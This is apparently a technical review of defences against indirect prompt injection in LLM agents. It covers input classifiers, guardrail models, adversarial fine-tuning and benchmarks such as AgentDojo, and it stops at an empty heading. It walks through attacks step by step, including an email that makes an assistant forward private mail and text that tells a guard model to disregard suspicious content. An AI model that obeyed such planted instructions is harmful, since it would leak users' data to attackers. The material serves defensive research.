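# Input classifiers, guardrail models and adversarial fine-tuning as defences against prompt injection in LLM agents

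## How injected text takes over an agent, and why the first defences examined the text

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process, and the model follows them as though its user or developer had written them. The attack matters most for LLM agents, which are language models connected to tools. Tools are functions that do things like read a mailbox, open a web page, send a message or pay a bill. The text a tool returns to the model is called the tool result, and strangers have often written part of it. Planting instructions there is called indirect prompt injection, or injection for short.

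Developers' first defences worked on the text itself. An input classifier is a small model trained to score how likely a piece of text is to be an injection. A guardrail model is a second language model that judges what the agent reads or is about to do. Adversarial fine-tuning further trains the agent's own model on examples that contain injections, with the safe behaviour as the target. Each defence works only to the extent that a model can recognise or resist the attack, which depends on how the attack works.

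### One email, step by step

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe about the simplest case there is. (They work at Google DeepMind and were testing its Gemini models.) A user lets an assistant read and send her mail. Then:

1. The user asks for a summary of her latest email.
2. The model outputs a function call, a short structured text that names a tool and the arguments for it. The software around the model runs the call and fetches the newest message.
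3. The software adds the message to the model's context, which is all the text the model has to go on: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, earlier conversation, perhaps other private mail.
4. The newest message comes from an attacker. Somewhere in it is an instruction to forward the user's private emails to an outside address.
5. The model produces its next output. If the injection works, that output contains a second function call, one that sends the private mail to the attacker, and the software runs it just as it ran the first.

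The mail server delivered a message and the software ran a correctly formatted call, without anyone guessing a password or any program crashing. The user may even get her summary.

Shi and colleagues write the last step as

$$y = M(\text{combine}(x_{user},\, d_{priv},\, x_{adv}))$$

where $M$ is the model, $x_{user}$ the user's request, $d_{priv}$ the private data in the context, $x_{adv}$ the attacker's text and $y$ the output. The attack succeeds if $y$ contains the attacker's chosen function call, with the private data in it and in the right format. Otherwise it fails. The attacker does not know $d_{priv}$ in advance and doesn't need to, because the model fills it in. The trouble starts with "combine", which joins three texts of very different standing into one.

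### One stream and no parser

An LLM receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers label parts of the sequence as, for example, the user's turn or a tool result. But the labels are tokens too, and nothing in the model's architecture forces it to treat the text after a tool label as data rather than instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that a model's internal representation of who wrote a passage depends more on the passage's style than on its label.

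Models are also trained to follow instructions, which makes them useful, but Shi and colleagues found that models that do this better are in some cases easier to attack. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) saw the same tendency across ten models in *AgentDojo*. They attribute part of it to weaker models often failing at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. A low attack success rate against a weak model is therefore poor evidence that the model is safe.

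Databases once had a very similar problem, which parameterised queries solve. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a careless program builds its query by inserting a user's input directly into a line of SQL. Someone who types a fragment of SQL into the user-name field can then add a command, such as one that deletes a table. With a parameterised query, the program sends the query with a placeholder where the input belongs. The database parses the query before the input goes in and then treats the input only as a value, so the input can't become a command, whatever it contains.

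Willison drew this parallel in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the post that gave the attack its name, and wished for the same fix, an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with two such slots, and that injections in the data slot still worked. In April 2023 Willison added a note to the post saying that the idea now looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of these models. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he quotes an exchange that gives one reason. SQL injection comes from an error of syntax, so correcting the syntax fixes it, but a prompt has no formal syntax to correct.

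In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks is harmful because security engineers who know SQL injection assume prompt injection is conceptually similar. An LLM, he says, does not distinguish "data" from "instructions" and only predicts the next token. He prefers to treat the model as a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party can trick into misusing its authority, and calls it "inherently confusable". Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) keep the comparison in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* but reach a similar conclusion. They argue that a parser can separate code from data in SQL because SQL has a grammar, and that natural language has none. They also cite measurements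 by Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably gave current models a usable separation between instructions and data.

These arguments don't prove that prompt injection is impossible to fix. David C says there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix it properly, and a different architecture might change that. But as long as instructions and data share the same stream, a defence that works within it can only make attacks less likely to succeed. People disagree about whether that is enough. Willison (2022), in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, argued that a 99% solution is no good in security because attackers will look for the remaining 1%, though he allowed that 95% might be enough for some applications.

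### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the person typing the prompt supplies the malicious instruction, for example to make a translation service do something other than translate. In an indirect injection, a third party puts the instruction in content that the system will later retrieve, as in the email case. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its developer's rules, typically to obtain harmful content.

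Writers disagree about how prompt injection and jailbreaking are related. Shi and colleagues class jailbreaking as a type of direct injection. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that joins a trusted prompt to untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters.

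A jailbreak usually asks for something the model should give to nobody, so a filter can look for the forbidden subject. An injection may ask for something that would be fine if the user had requested it, such as forwarding messages to an address. The text alone may not show who wrote it, so a filter's good results on jailbreaks are weak evidence that it will catch injections.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

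A typical attacker controls some of what the agent will read and nothing else. In the email case, he can write to the user but cannot edit her request, change the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or alter the software that runs the function calls.

Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary more. Shi and colleagues assume he knows what the user tends to ask, roughly which tools the agent will call and what kinds of data it might fetch, but not the private data itself. He can query the model while he prepares the email, and he sees either only its outputs (black-box access) or also its output probabilities or an approximation of them (grey-box access). Narisetty and colleagues assume he knows the design of the whole system, including the defence, and revises his text to get past it. The stronger assumption seems right for testing, because some popular detectors can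 be downloaded publicly and an attacker can practise on his own copy.

Shi and colleagues worry most about universal injections, texts that work across many users and requests, because an attacker has to develop such a text only once and can then send it to everybody.

This model assumes that the user's own request is trustworthy, which is a simplification. Greshake and colleagues describe users who copy a passage containing an injection from an attacker's website and paste it into the chat. The injection is then part of the user's turn, so a defence that examines only tool results misses it.

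### Attack success, false alarms and utility

Three numbers recur in nearly every evaluation. The first is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker achieves their goal. If a tester sends one injected email to each of 200 test mailboxes and the agent forwards private mail from 30 of them, the ASR is 15%. If the tester instead tries ten different emails on each mailbox and counts the mailbox as lost when any of them works, the ASR will be at least as high as for any one of those emails alone, and usually higher, even though the agent hasn't changed. An ASR therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it counts attempts or cases.

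The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that a detector flags. The difficult cases are harmless texts that resemble attacks, such as a message from the IT department that warns staff about injections and quotes one. Willison anticipated this problem in 2022, when he pointed out that a translation service behind an injection filter could not translate a blog post about injections.

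Debenedetti and colleagues measure utility in two ways. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent does the user's task correctly and without adversarial side effects. An agent that summarises the email but also forwards the private mail scores zero on that case. An agent also scores zero if the injected text confuses it and it does neither, even though the attack failed.

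A detector with a low FPR can still reduce utility substantially, because FPR is measured per text and utility per task, and one task may involve many texts. If a detector flags a harmless email with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, then a task that reads $n$ harmless emails sets off at least one false alarm with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. With an FPR of 1% and twenty harmless emails to summarise, this probability is about 18%, so a system that aborts at every alarm would fail to complete nearly a fifth of such tasks.

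### AgentDojo

Most later results come from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs. It simulates four workplaces, each with its own data, tools, user tasks and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. The attacked cases are all the possible pairs of a user task and an injection task from the same workplace.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Attacked cases |
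|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The running email example would fit into the Workspace suite, where one of the attacker's goals is to make the agent send him a security code from the user's mail. The benchmark inserts the injection at placeholders in the environment where a stranger could really write, such as the body of an email. Each user task comes with a correct sequence of function calls, so the benchmark can put the injection in something the agent will read.

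After each run, ordinary code scores the result by checking the state of the simulated mailbox or bank account to determine whether the email was sent or the money moved. The designers avoided using an LLM as the judge because an injection that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge.

The 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest, but they show why average attack success should be read alongside benign utility and the results for individual tasks. Without any attack, the models of the time solved fewer than 66% of the tasks. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, but the rate varied widely. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack suite succeeded 92% of the time, probably because the attacker there writes a large part of what the tools return, while one travel task that required two unrelated malicious actions never succeeded. Adding a detector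 reduced attack success to 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that benign utility fell significantly.

AgentDojo has changed since then. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 task combinations, so percentages from different years may be based on different totals. AgentDojo is still the common benchmark, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it as the main test for 13 models from six providers.

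Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks, including adaptive ones, which the attacker revises in response to the particular defence. But most headline results rest on its fixed set of injections, as Narisetty and colleagues point out. These results are ASRs under static attack, which measure only how well a defence resists texts written before it existed.

### From a tweet to three kinds of defence

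According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the weakness privately on 3 May 2022. It became public on 11 September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter of GPT-3 following instructions in a text it had been asked to translate. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day, though someone on Twitter had already used the phrase in May. By 15 September, users were making a recruitment company's automated Twitter account say whatever they liked.

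The first remedies changed the wording of the prompt. Goodside had tried a prompt that warned the model about tricks in the text, but the injection still worked. He then suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks within a strict data format, and another user found a way around that.

On 17 September, five days after naming the attack, Willison listed three common proposals: classify the incoming text, classify the output, or rearrange the prompt. He thus described both the input classifier and the guardrail model in outline. He also included a standard objection to guardrail models, using an example by Marco Buono in which the injected text contains instructions for the detector as well as the translator.

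All of this concerned what a user types. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect injections, which arrive in text the system retrieves, on Bing Chat and code-completion tools. They also predicted attacks on assistants that read and send mail, including injections that spread from mailbox to mailbox. They noticed that some systems at the time filtered the user's input but not the retrieved text. Such a filter would not have checked an email that carried an injection. A classifier for agents therefore has to read tool results, which are longer and more varied than what a user types.

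Fine-tuning against injections followed. In June 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues cited StruQ and the instruction hierarchy, two methods from that year that train a model to prioritise its proper instructions, alongside commercial detectors and ways of marking untrusted text. Fine-tuning probably came later because it requires a training run and access to the model's weights, while anyone with an API key can reword a prompt.

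### Why the text came first

The practical reason is that all of these defences can be added to an existing agent. A classifier goes between the tool and the model. AgentDojo's version is one extra component that reads each tool result and stops the run if it detects an injection. A guardrail model adds one model call. Fine-tuning replaces the weights and can leave the tools and the surrounding software unchanged. By contrast, Narisetty and colleagues say that CaMeL, a later system that puts the control outside the model, requires developers to rewrite the agent, though they list other such systems that do not.

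Habit must have played a part too, though the evidence for that is thinner. Willison compared injection filters to an older practice on web forums, which tried to block malicious scripts by stripping out anything that looked like an HTML tag and so prevented people from discussing HTML. In the RedMonk interview *Simon Willison on Industry's Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, he and his host discuss how people often confuse moderation, which stops a model from saying bad things, with security, which stops an attacker from making it leak data or misuse a tool. AI companies already had moderation filters and jailbreak detectors, and applying them to injections was an easy next step. Scoring emails for injections also closely resembles scoring them for spam, but that link is inferred from the resemblance, not documented.

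Adversarial fine-tuning grew out of research on image classifiers, which showed that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. Training on such pictures became a standard response. Shi and colleagues trace the weakness of LLMs back to that literature, and accept the academic consensus that training alone does not fully solve the problem. They also report that many studies found adversarial training made models worse at ordinary work, but say that they avoided this with enough care.

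Narisetty and colleagues call all these defences in-band because they operate on or inside the model and the channel under attack. The term also fits an example they mention from telephony, where phone networks once carried control tones on the voice channel and callers could forge them, until the industry moved signalling elsewhere. An out-of-band defence is outside the model and permits or refuses actions by fixed rules. In the email case, it might refuse to send anything to an unfamiliar address once a stranger's message is in the context, whatever the model outputs.

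The same paper calls input classifiers, guardrail models, jailbreak detectors and adversarial fine-tuning "the first generation of defenses", and systems that enforce rules outside the model the second. It argues that adaptive attackers broke the first generation and that the second should face the same test. The labels match the order in which the defences appeared only roughly, since Willison published a design that separates a privileged model from one that reads untrusted text in April 2023, before the first-generation defence StruQ appeared. The first-generation methods are also still in use.

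When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, listed training that rewards the model for ignoring malicious instructions, overlapping guardrails, and new systems to detect and block attacks. His statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces in *Prompt injection*, also calls injection an unsolved problem. That December, David C still counted detection and training among the active areas of research. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a guardrail to check an agent's actions before the tools run. Its tests include AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which some third-party instructions are helpful. Such instructions are common in real email. For example, a colleague may ask for a signed form back, and the user may well want the agent to act on that request.

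## Building and tuning an input classifier

An input classifier's score usually lies between 0 and 1. The developer sets a threshold, and the classifier flags any text that scores above it. In the email example, the software would score the newest message after fetching it and before adding it to the agent's context.

Most published classifiers for detecting prompt injection are small encoders of the BERT type, which process a whole passage at once and turn it into a list of numbers that a final layer converts to a score. The usual starting point is DeBERTa, an openly licensed encoder from Microsoft. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024) has 86 million parameters, plus 192 million that encode its vocabulary, and runs without specialised hardware. This makes it practical for a developer to screen every tool result.

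### Collecting injections and harmless text

The training data consists of texts labelled as injections or harmless. For *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) started from public datasets that pair a task with a passage to work on. They made injections by inserting a second task into the passage with one of four published methods, and added entries from a public hacking competition. The harmless texts were unaltered task-and-passage pairs and ordinary chatbot requests. The team trained a detector, also called PromptShield, on about 20,000 of these samples. It is unrelated to Microsoft's Prompt Shields.

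A classifier can do well on a test by memorising the stock phrases that attackers use to introduce a new task. Jacob and colleagues therefore used ten such phrases in training and eleven different ones in testing, and drew the two sets from different source datasets.

The harmless half of the training data is harder to get right. If it contains no instructions, the classifier learns to treat every instruction as an attack. Real tool results are full of harmless instructions, such as requests for signatures in emails, prompts to click a button on web pages, and the steps in manuals. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a good solution for web pages. It inserts a malicious text into a page, for instance as a pop-up or a comment, and then makes a second version with a harmless text in the same kind of place, so that the classifier can't infer the label from the presence of a pop-up alone.

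Training data can also lack injections in some file formats. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) pooled 20 public datasets and found few injections in formats such as CSV, so it added 435 generated samples in 17 formats, including email, HTML and log files. The final set had 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections.

It's unclear how much training data is enough. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, PromptShield caught 62.0% of injections with 1,000 training samples, 89.6% with 5,000 and 94.8% with 20,000. But at an FPR of 0.05%, the 5,000-sample version did slightly better than the 20,000-sample one (50.7% against 47.5%), so either the extra data had stopped helping there or the measurement is too noisy to tell.

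### From text to score

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained encoder and adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\big[\,y \log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,\big]$$

where $s$ is the score and $y$ is 1 for an injection and 0 for harmless text. The loss is large when the classifier gives an injection a score near 0 or a harmless text a score near 1. Li and Liu went through their data three times, which is a small training job by current standards.

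Meta changed this objective for its second version. According to Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, training adds a penalty on harmless texts based on their energy, which in its usual form is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

where the $f_i(x)$ are the network's raw outputs for the possible labels. Energy is strongly negative when the network produces a large raw output for some label. Penalising that on harmless texts discourages the network from fitting the particular harmless examples in its training data too closely. On a private Meta test, the share of attacks caught at 1% FPR rose from 21.2% with the first version to 97.5% with the second. Meta credits the new loss, though it had also enlarged the training data and narrowed the definition of an attack.

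These encoders accept at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words of English, but tool results are often much longer. Meta advises splitting long text into segments and scanning them in parallel. The natural rule is then to give the whole tool result its highest segment score. Overlapping the segments makes it less likely that a boundary will cut an injection in two.

Splitting a text makes a false alarm more likely, because the classifier can wrongly flag any of the windows. A 5,000-token web page makes 10 windows without overlap and 13 if neighbouring windows share 128 tokens. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless windows, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 1% of harmless ten-window pages. A developer should therefore measure the FPR on whole tool results, because the rate on short test sentences will be much lower than the rate in deployment.

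### The user's prompt and the tool result

Developers can run the same classifier on user prompts and tool results, but the two tasks differ. User prompts are supposed to contain instructions, and users have little reason to attack themselves, so a filter on prompts is mainly for detecting jailbreaks, unless the user has pasted in someone else's text. Instructions addressed to the model are rarer in tool results and more dangerous.

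Meta's first Prompt Guard handled this with three labels: benign, jailbreak and injection. The jailbreak label covered explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, and the injection label covered any out-of-place command, such as a sentence on a web page asking the assistant to recommend one product over the others. Meta suggested filtering third-party text for both, but users' text only for jailbreaks, so that people could phrase their requests freely. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a hosted service, also takes the user's prompt and any documents as separate inputs.

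Jacob and colleagues measured the trade-off in using one model to screen both chatbot requests and application data, meaning prompts combined with a passage. They trained one version of PromptShield with chatbot requests among the harmless samples and one without, then set each threshold to give a 0.05% false positive rate (FPR) on application data. Leaving out the chatbot requests raised the share of injections caught from 53.7% to 70.9%, but also raised the share of harmless chat requests wrongly flagged from 0.06% to 0.32%. A team that only wants to screen tool results would probably do better without the chat data.

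### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 tool results, and attackers have poisoned 100 of them. A detector that catches 90% of injections at 1% FPR raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the detector could keep catching 90% at 0.01% FPR, there would be about 100 false alarms and nearly half of all alarms would be real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

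$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of texts that are poisoned, $r$ the recall (the share of injections the detector catches) and $f$ the FPR. When $\pi$ is one in ten thousand, $f$ dominates the result.

Recall doesn't stay fixed when a developer raises the threshold, though. Jacob and colleagues published PromptShield's recall at four FPRs, and applying those rates to the same million tool results gives:

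| FPR | Recall | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 88 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 65 | 1,000 | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 48 | 500 | 8.7% |

Even at the strictest setting, where the detector misses more than half the attacks, it raises more than ten false alarms for each attack it catches. These figures are probably optimistic for an agent, because the benchmark excludes tool calls and because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. They say that in retrospect they should have used a separate validation set.

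False alarms also add up within a task. If errors are independent, an agent that reads 30 harmless tool results at a 1% FPR has a 26% chance ($1-0.99^{30}$) of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance at or below 1%, the FPR must be no higher than about 0.034% per tool result, or one in 3,000.

### Setting the threshold

Jacob and colleagues recommend choosing a target FPR first and then finding the threshold that produces it. The developer scores a large set of harmless texts not used in training and sets the threshold so that only the target share scores above it. The common default of 0.5 weights a missed attack and a false alarm equally, which makes little sense when nearly all the traffic is harmless. On their benchmark, Meta's first Prompt Guard at 0.5 flagged 2.9% of harmless texts and caught only 22.8% of injections. Lowering its FPR to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988.

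Very low FPRs are hard to measure. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ independent harmless texts, one can say with 95% confidence only that its FPR is below roughly $3/n$. To show that a detector meets the one-in-3,000 target, a developer needs it to raise no false alarms on about 9,000 harmless tool results, which should come from the agent's own traffic. PromptShield's test set had about 24,000 samples, so its threshold for 0.05% FPR was based on at most a dozen false alarms. Jacob and colleagues found that their results at extremely low FPRs varied with the random choice of validation data.

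Evaluations often summarise a detector by its AUC, the area under the curve of recall against FPR. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. AUC averages performance over every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use. In Meta's private test, the first Prompt Guard and the larger Prompt Guard 2 had similar AUCs, 0.987 and 0.998, but at 1% FPR they caught 21.2% and 97.5% of attacks respectively.

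A developer can also set the threshold by its effect on the agent. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's open-source toolkit for protecting agents, compared detectors on AgentDojo this way, setting each one's threshold so that its false alarms reduced the agent's utility by 3%. I think this is the better method for anyone with a realistic set of tasks to run, since users notice whether the agent completes their tasks.

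### What a hit does

The software can respond to a hit in several ways:

- It can block, which means ending the run. AgentDojo's detector does this.
- It can remove the flagged text and let the agent continue. In LlamaFirewall's example of a travel agent reading a poisoned blog, the software drops the page from the context.
- It can warn the user or ask for approval before the agent goes on.
- It can log the hit and do nothing else. Meta suggests using the scores to decide which texts people should investigate and label, which also produces training data for the next version.

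Blocking leaves an attacker nothing to exploit, but a false alarm stops the whole task. If the user asked for a summary of twenty emails, removing one harmless email loses a twentieth of the summary, while blocking loses all of it. Removing only the flagged window loses even less, but part of the injection may survive in the next window. Warnings work only while they are rare, because people soon stop reading them if 99 out of 100 are false. One sensible arrangement is to set two thresholds, removing content that scores above the higher one and logging content that scores between the two.

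LlamaFirewall's main results show the trade-off between security and utility when a flag stops the agent. Chennabasappa and colleagues used Prompt Guard 2 to scan recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models. They counted an attack as prevented if the scanner flagged the run, and an ordinary task as failed if the scanner wrongly flagged it. Attack success fell from 17.6% to 7.5%, and utility from 47.7% to 47.0%. Because the runs were recorded, the test couldn't show how an agent would have continued if the software had removed a passage instead. Chennabasappa and colleagues also note that the attacks were all of one narrow kind.

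### Over-defence

Li and Liu use the term over-defence for a detector flagging harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. In one of their examples, a programmer asks whether to ignore a warning in code. Protect AI's detector put nearly all its attention on the word "ignore" and labelled the question an injection. This is shortcut learning, where a model picks up a feature that predicts the label in its training data but doesn't determine it.

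NotInject is a test set for measuring over-defence. The researchers who built it ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of harmless texts, and kept those that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and then three people with security expertise removed words that had nothing to do with attacks. A language model used the remaining 113 words to write 339 harmless sentences, a third of them containing one of the words, a third containing two and a third containing three. The researchers checked every sentence by hand.

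| Detector | NotInject sentences passed as harmless | Other harmless texts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (a general safety model) | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard let through only 3 of the 339 NotInject sentences, which may partly reflect how its labels were read. Jacob and colleagues noticed that it gave the injection label even to harmless inputs such as "hello!", and its developers told them that the jailbreak label was closer to what they meant by an injection. If Li and Liu counted both labels as detections, that would explain much of the poor score. Llama Guard 3 has the opposite problem. It flags almost nothing, so it does very well on a set with no attacks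 in it, which is why NotInject scores are only useful alongside recall.

To remedy this, Li and Liu feed the trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any flagged token shows a bias. They then have a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences using combinations of the flagged tokens, add these to the training data and retrain the classifier from scratch. This raised the share of NotInject sentences that the classifier passed from 64.3% to 87.3%, and recall rose slightly. Continuing to train the existing classifier on the new data raised the share only to 68.1%, which suggests that the shortcut is hard to unlearn.

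The NotInject result probably overstates InjecGuard's accuracy, because the corrective sentences came from the same language model as the test sentences and followed the same scheme of one, two or three trigger words. InjecGuard also still flagged 14% of the other harmless texts at its default threshold. When Jacob and colleagues limited it to a 1% false positive rate on their own benchmark, it caught 20.4% of injections.

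The experiments also showed how easily a detector can become over-defensive. Adding the 435 samples in unusual formats raised recall from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the share of NotInject sentences that the detector let through fell from 75.2% to 64.3%. Anyone who retrains a detector on newly discovered attacks should rerun a test like NotInject each time.

### The published detectors compared

Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a widely used open detector for English text. The company tested it on over 20,000 prompts held out of training. When a user asked about the training data (timesler, in *Details of training dataset(s)*), the company said that it combined public datasets with its own injections and that some details were confidential. Li and Liu's detector is now called PIGuard.

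| Detector | Parameters | Training data | Makers' own static result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 86M, plus 192M for vocabulary | Public datasets, synthetic injections, attacks on earlier versions | 71.4% recall at 1.0% FPR on indirect injections |
| Prompt Guard 2 (large) | 86M, plus vocabulary | As above, expanded | 97.5% recall at 1% FPR on explicit jailbreaks |
| Prompt Guard 2 (small) | 22M, plus vocabulary | As above, expanded | 88.7% recall at 1% FPR on explicit jailbreaks |
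| Protect AI v2 | 184M | Public datasets and own injections, partly undisclosed | 99.7% recall, 91.6% precision |
| InjecGuard (PIGuard) | 184M | About 77,000 samples, all open, plus 1,000 corrective ones | 77.4% recall, 14% FPR on ordinary harmless text |
| PromptShield | 8 billion | 20,000 samples, all open | 94.8% recall at 1% FPR |

The last column can't be used to rank the detectors, because each maker used a different test. Protect AI's precision (the share of its alarms that were real), recall and 95.25% accuracy together imply that about half of its test set was attacks and that its FPR was about 9%, even though the precision sounds good. Jacob and colleagues found that the same detector caught 2.0% of injections at 1% FPR.

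At roughly 1% FPR, the first Prompt Guard's published recall is 71.4% on Meta's set of indirect injections, 21.2% on Meta's later private set of jailbreaks and 12.8% on the PromptShield benchmark. It caught over 99% of attacks in test data from the same sources as its training data. Most of the difference must come from the test sets, including which label counts as a detection. A developer who wants to know how well a detector works on company email therefore has to test it there. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation also recommends fine-tuning on the application's own data.

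PromptShield's headline results come from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about forty times the size of the usual encoder, fine-tuned to output a single token, 1 or 0. When Jacob and colleagues trained the smaller DeBERTa encoder on the same data, it caught 43.2% of injections at a 1% false positive rate. This was worse than the Llama model but better than every earlier detector they tested, so the data accounts for some of the improvement and the size for the rest.

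Larger detectors are slower, though speed also varies among small ones. Meta reports that its 86M-parameter models take 92.4 milliseconds to process 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and that its 22M model takes 19.3 milliseconds. Li and Liu measured about 15 milliseconds for DeBERTa-class detectors in their own set-up, probably on shorter texts, and 710 milliseconds for Lakera Guard, which runs as a remote service.

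Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Google's Model Armor are cloud services too. Customers send text and get a verdict back, but they can't inspect the model's weights or retrain it. Using one of these services saves them from building a detector, though they still have to measure its recall and FPR on their own traffic.

### WARD: training the attacker and the guard together

Cao et al. built WARD (ICML 2026) for agents that browse the web. It has either 0.8 or 2 billion parameters, more than the encoders above, and reads the page's HTML, a screenshot and the user's instruction. The screenshot lets it catch injections that appear only in an image, which a text classifier can't detect.

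The training set has 177,585 samples from 709 real web addresses and 10 replicas of platforms such as email, messaging and social media. The team had a browsing agent carry out harmless tasks on each site and saved what it saw at every step. They then inserted malicious or harmless text, with six kinds of attacker's goal. Training has three stages:

1. The guard learns from the main dataset to label a page, to say where the injection is, to name the attacker's goal and to give its reasons.
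2. It then trains on 21,000 more samples, half of them containing text aimed at the guard itself, such as instructions to disregard suspicious content.
3. An attacking model writes new injections for sites that the first two stages didn't use. It gets up to five attempts per case and keeps a memory of what worked and what failed. A validator discards texts that aren't plausible injections. The guard then trains on those that got past it, with a full reward for the right label and location and half for the right label alone. The updated guard faces the attacker again, and the cycle repeats.

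The second stage was necessary because, without it, recall for the 2-billion-parameter version fell as low as 17.3% on one benchmark when the page also contained text aimed at the guard. Recall with the second stage was 100% in every such test, and the tests used texts that weren't in the training data.

The smaller version caught 99.6% of injections on 50 sites and 6 platform replicas, all unseen, and every injection on four outside benchmarks. Three of those benchmarks measure only recall, so they don't show how often the guard would interrupt legitimate work. To measure false alarms, Cao and colleagues ran the guard alongside a GPT-4o agent on 802 harmless tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and it flagged 0.26% of 7,605 steps. Recall and precision imply an FPR of about 0.9% on their own test set, where many of the harmless pages contain inserted text.

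The WebArena figures can also be used to check the assumption that errors are independent. About 20 steps set off a false alarm. If these had been spread at random, they would have affected nearly 20 tasks, but the agent lost only 3. The other alarms must have been clustered within tasks or occurred in tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. The 26% calculated earlier is therefore probably too high for real agents, because tool results within a task resemble each other and developers care about how many tasks are completed.

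WARD is the strongest published result of this kind, but all the tests of it come from its developers, and real attackers may not resemble the one used to train it. A later section covers how WARD and the other classifiers perform against attackers who adapt to them.

### Perplexity, attention and activations

Some detectors need no labelled injections, or very few. A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

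$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after the tokens before it. The filter flags text whose perplexity is unusually high. It suits attacks made by automated search over tokens, which often look like gibberish. An injection in fluent English has ordinary perplexity and passes. Harmless tool results such as log files, product codes or encoded attachments can be very surprising to a language model, so one would expect plenty of false alarms on them.

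Other detectors examine a language model's internal state as the model processes the text. Attention Tracker uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and flags an input when attention moves from the original instruction to the injected one. It needs no separately trained classifier. TaskTracker compares activations, the numbers passed between a model's layers, before and after the model processes the outside text. *PIShield* (2025) also uses internal representations, in a single pass through an existing model without fine-tuning it.

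These detectors are attractive because they look for signs that the model is taking the text as an instruction, however the attacker phrased it. *PIShield* reports low FPRs for its own detector on two sets of long harmless texts, but extremely high ones for Attention Tracker and TaskTracker. This is a serious weakness in the earlier two, since agents routinely receive long tool results. All three also need access to a model's internals, as Jacob and colleagues note of Attention Tracker, and companies that sell models through an API generally don't give it. A developer could run a separate open model for detection, but the detector would then be reading the internal state of a different model from the one under attack.

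### When the text does not settle the label

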